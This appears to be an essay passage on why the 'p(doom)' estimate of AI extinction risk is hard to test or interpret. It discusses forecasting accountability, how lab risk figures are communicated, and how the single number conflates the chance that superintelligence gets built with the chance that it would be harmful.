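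The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, made forecasters accountable by having them define the outcome, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work well for human extinction. Even survival would prove little. Someone who thought in 2026 that a 10% and a 0.1% risk of extinction by 2036 were equally likely to be right, and who survived to 2036, should still give the 10% figure a 47% chance of having been right.

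Tetlock is now involved in a project that may provide a partial test. Its AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They put the chance that AI kills a tenth of the world's population at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford points out that people can observe the smaller losses, which may be evidence about the larger ones. They would be weaker evidence if Soares is right that an AI able to do enormous damage is probably also able to kill everyone, because a catastrophe might then come without many smaller disasters before it.

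Axios suggests that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public hears something more like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison shows why people were alarmed, but Boeing could support such a figure with tests and records of earlier flights. A researcher who means "I don't know, and I can't rule it out" would mislead fewer people by saying that along with the number.

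An accurate number can also leave out what matters. Harford recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but gave little thought to whether people would want that power in mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Harms detests p(doom) for a similar reason. It merges the chance that people will build superintelligence with the chance that superintelligence would kill them if built. One person may be 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but 90% sure that a ban will stop anyone from building it. Another may expect no ban, but think superintelligence is 90% likely to be safe. Both would give a p(doom) of about 10%. If the world's governments abandoned the idea of a ban, the first person's estimate would rise to 95%, while the second person's would stay the same.
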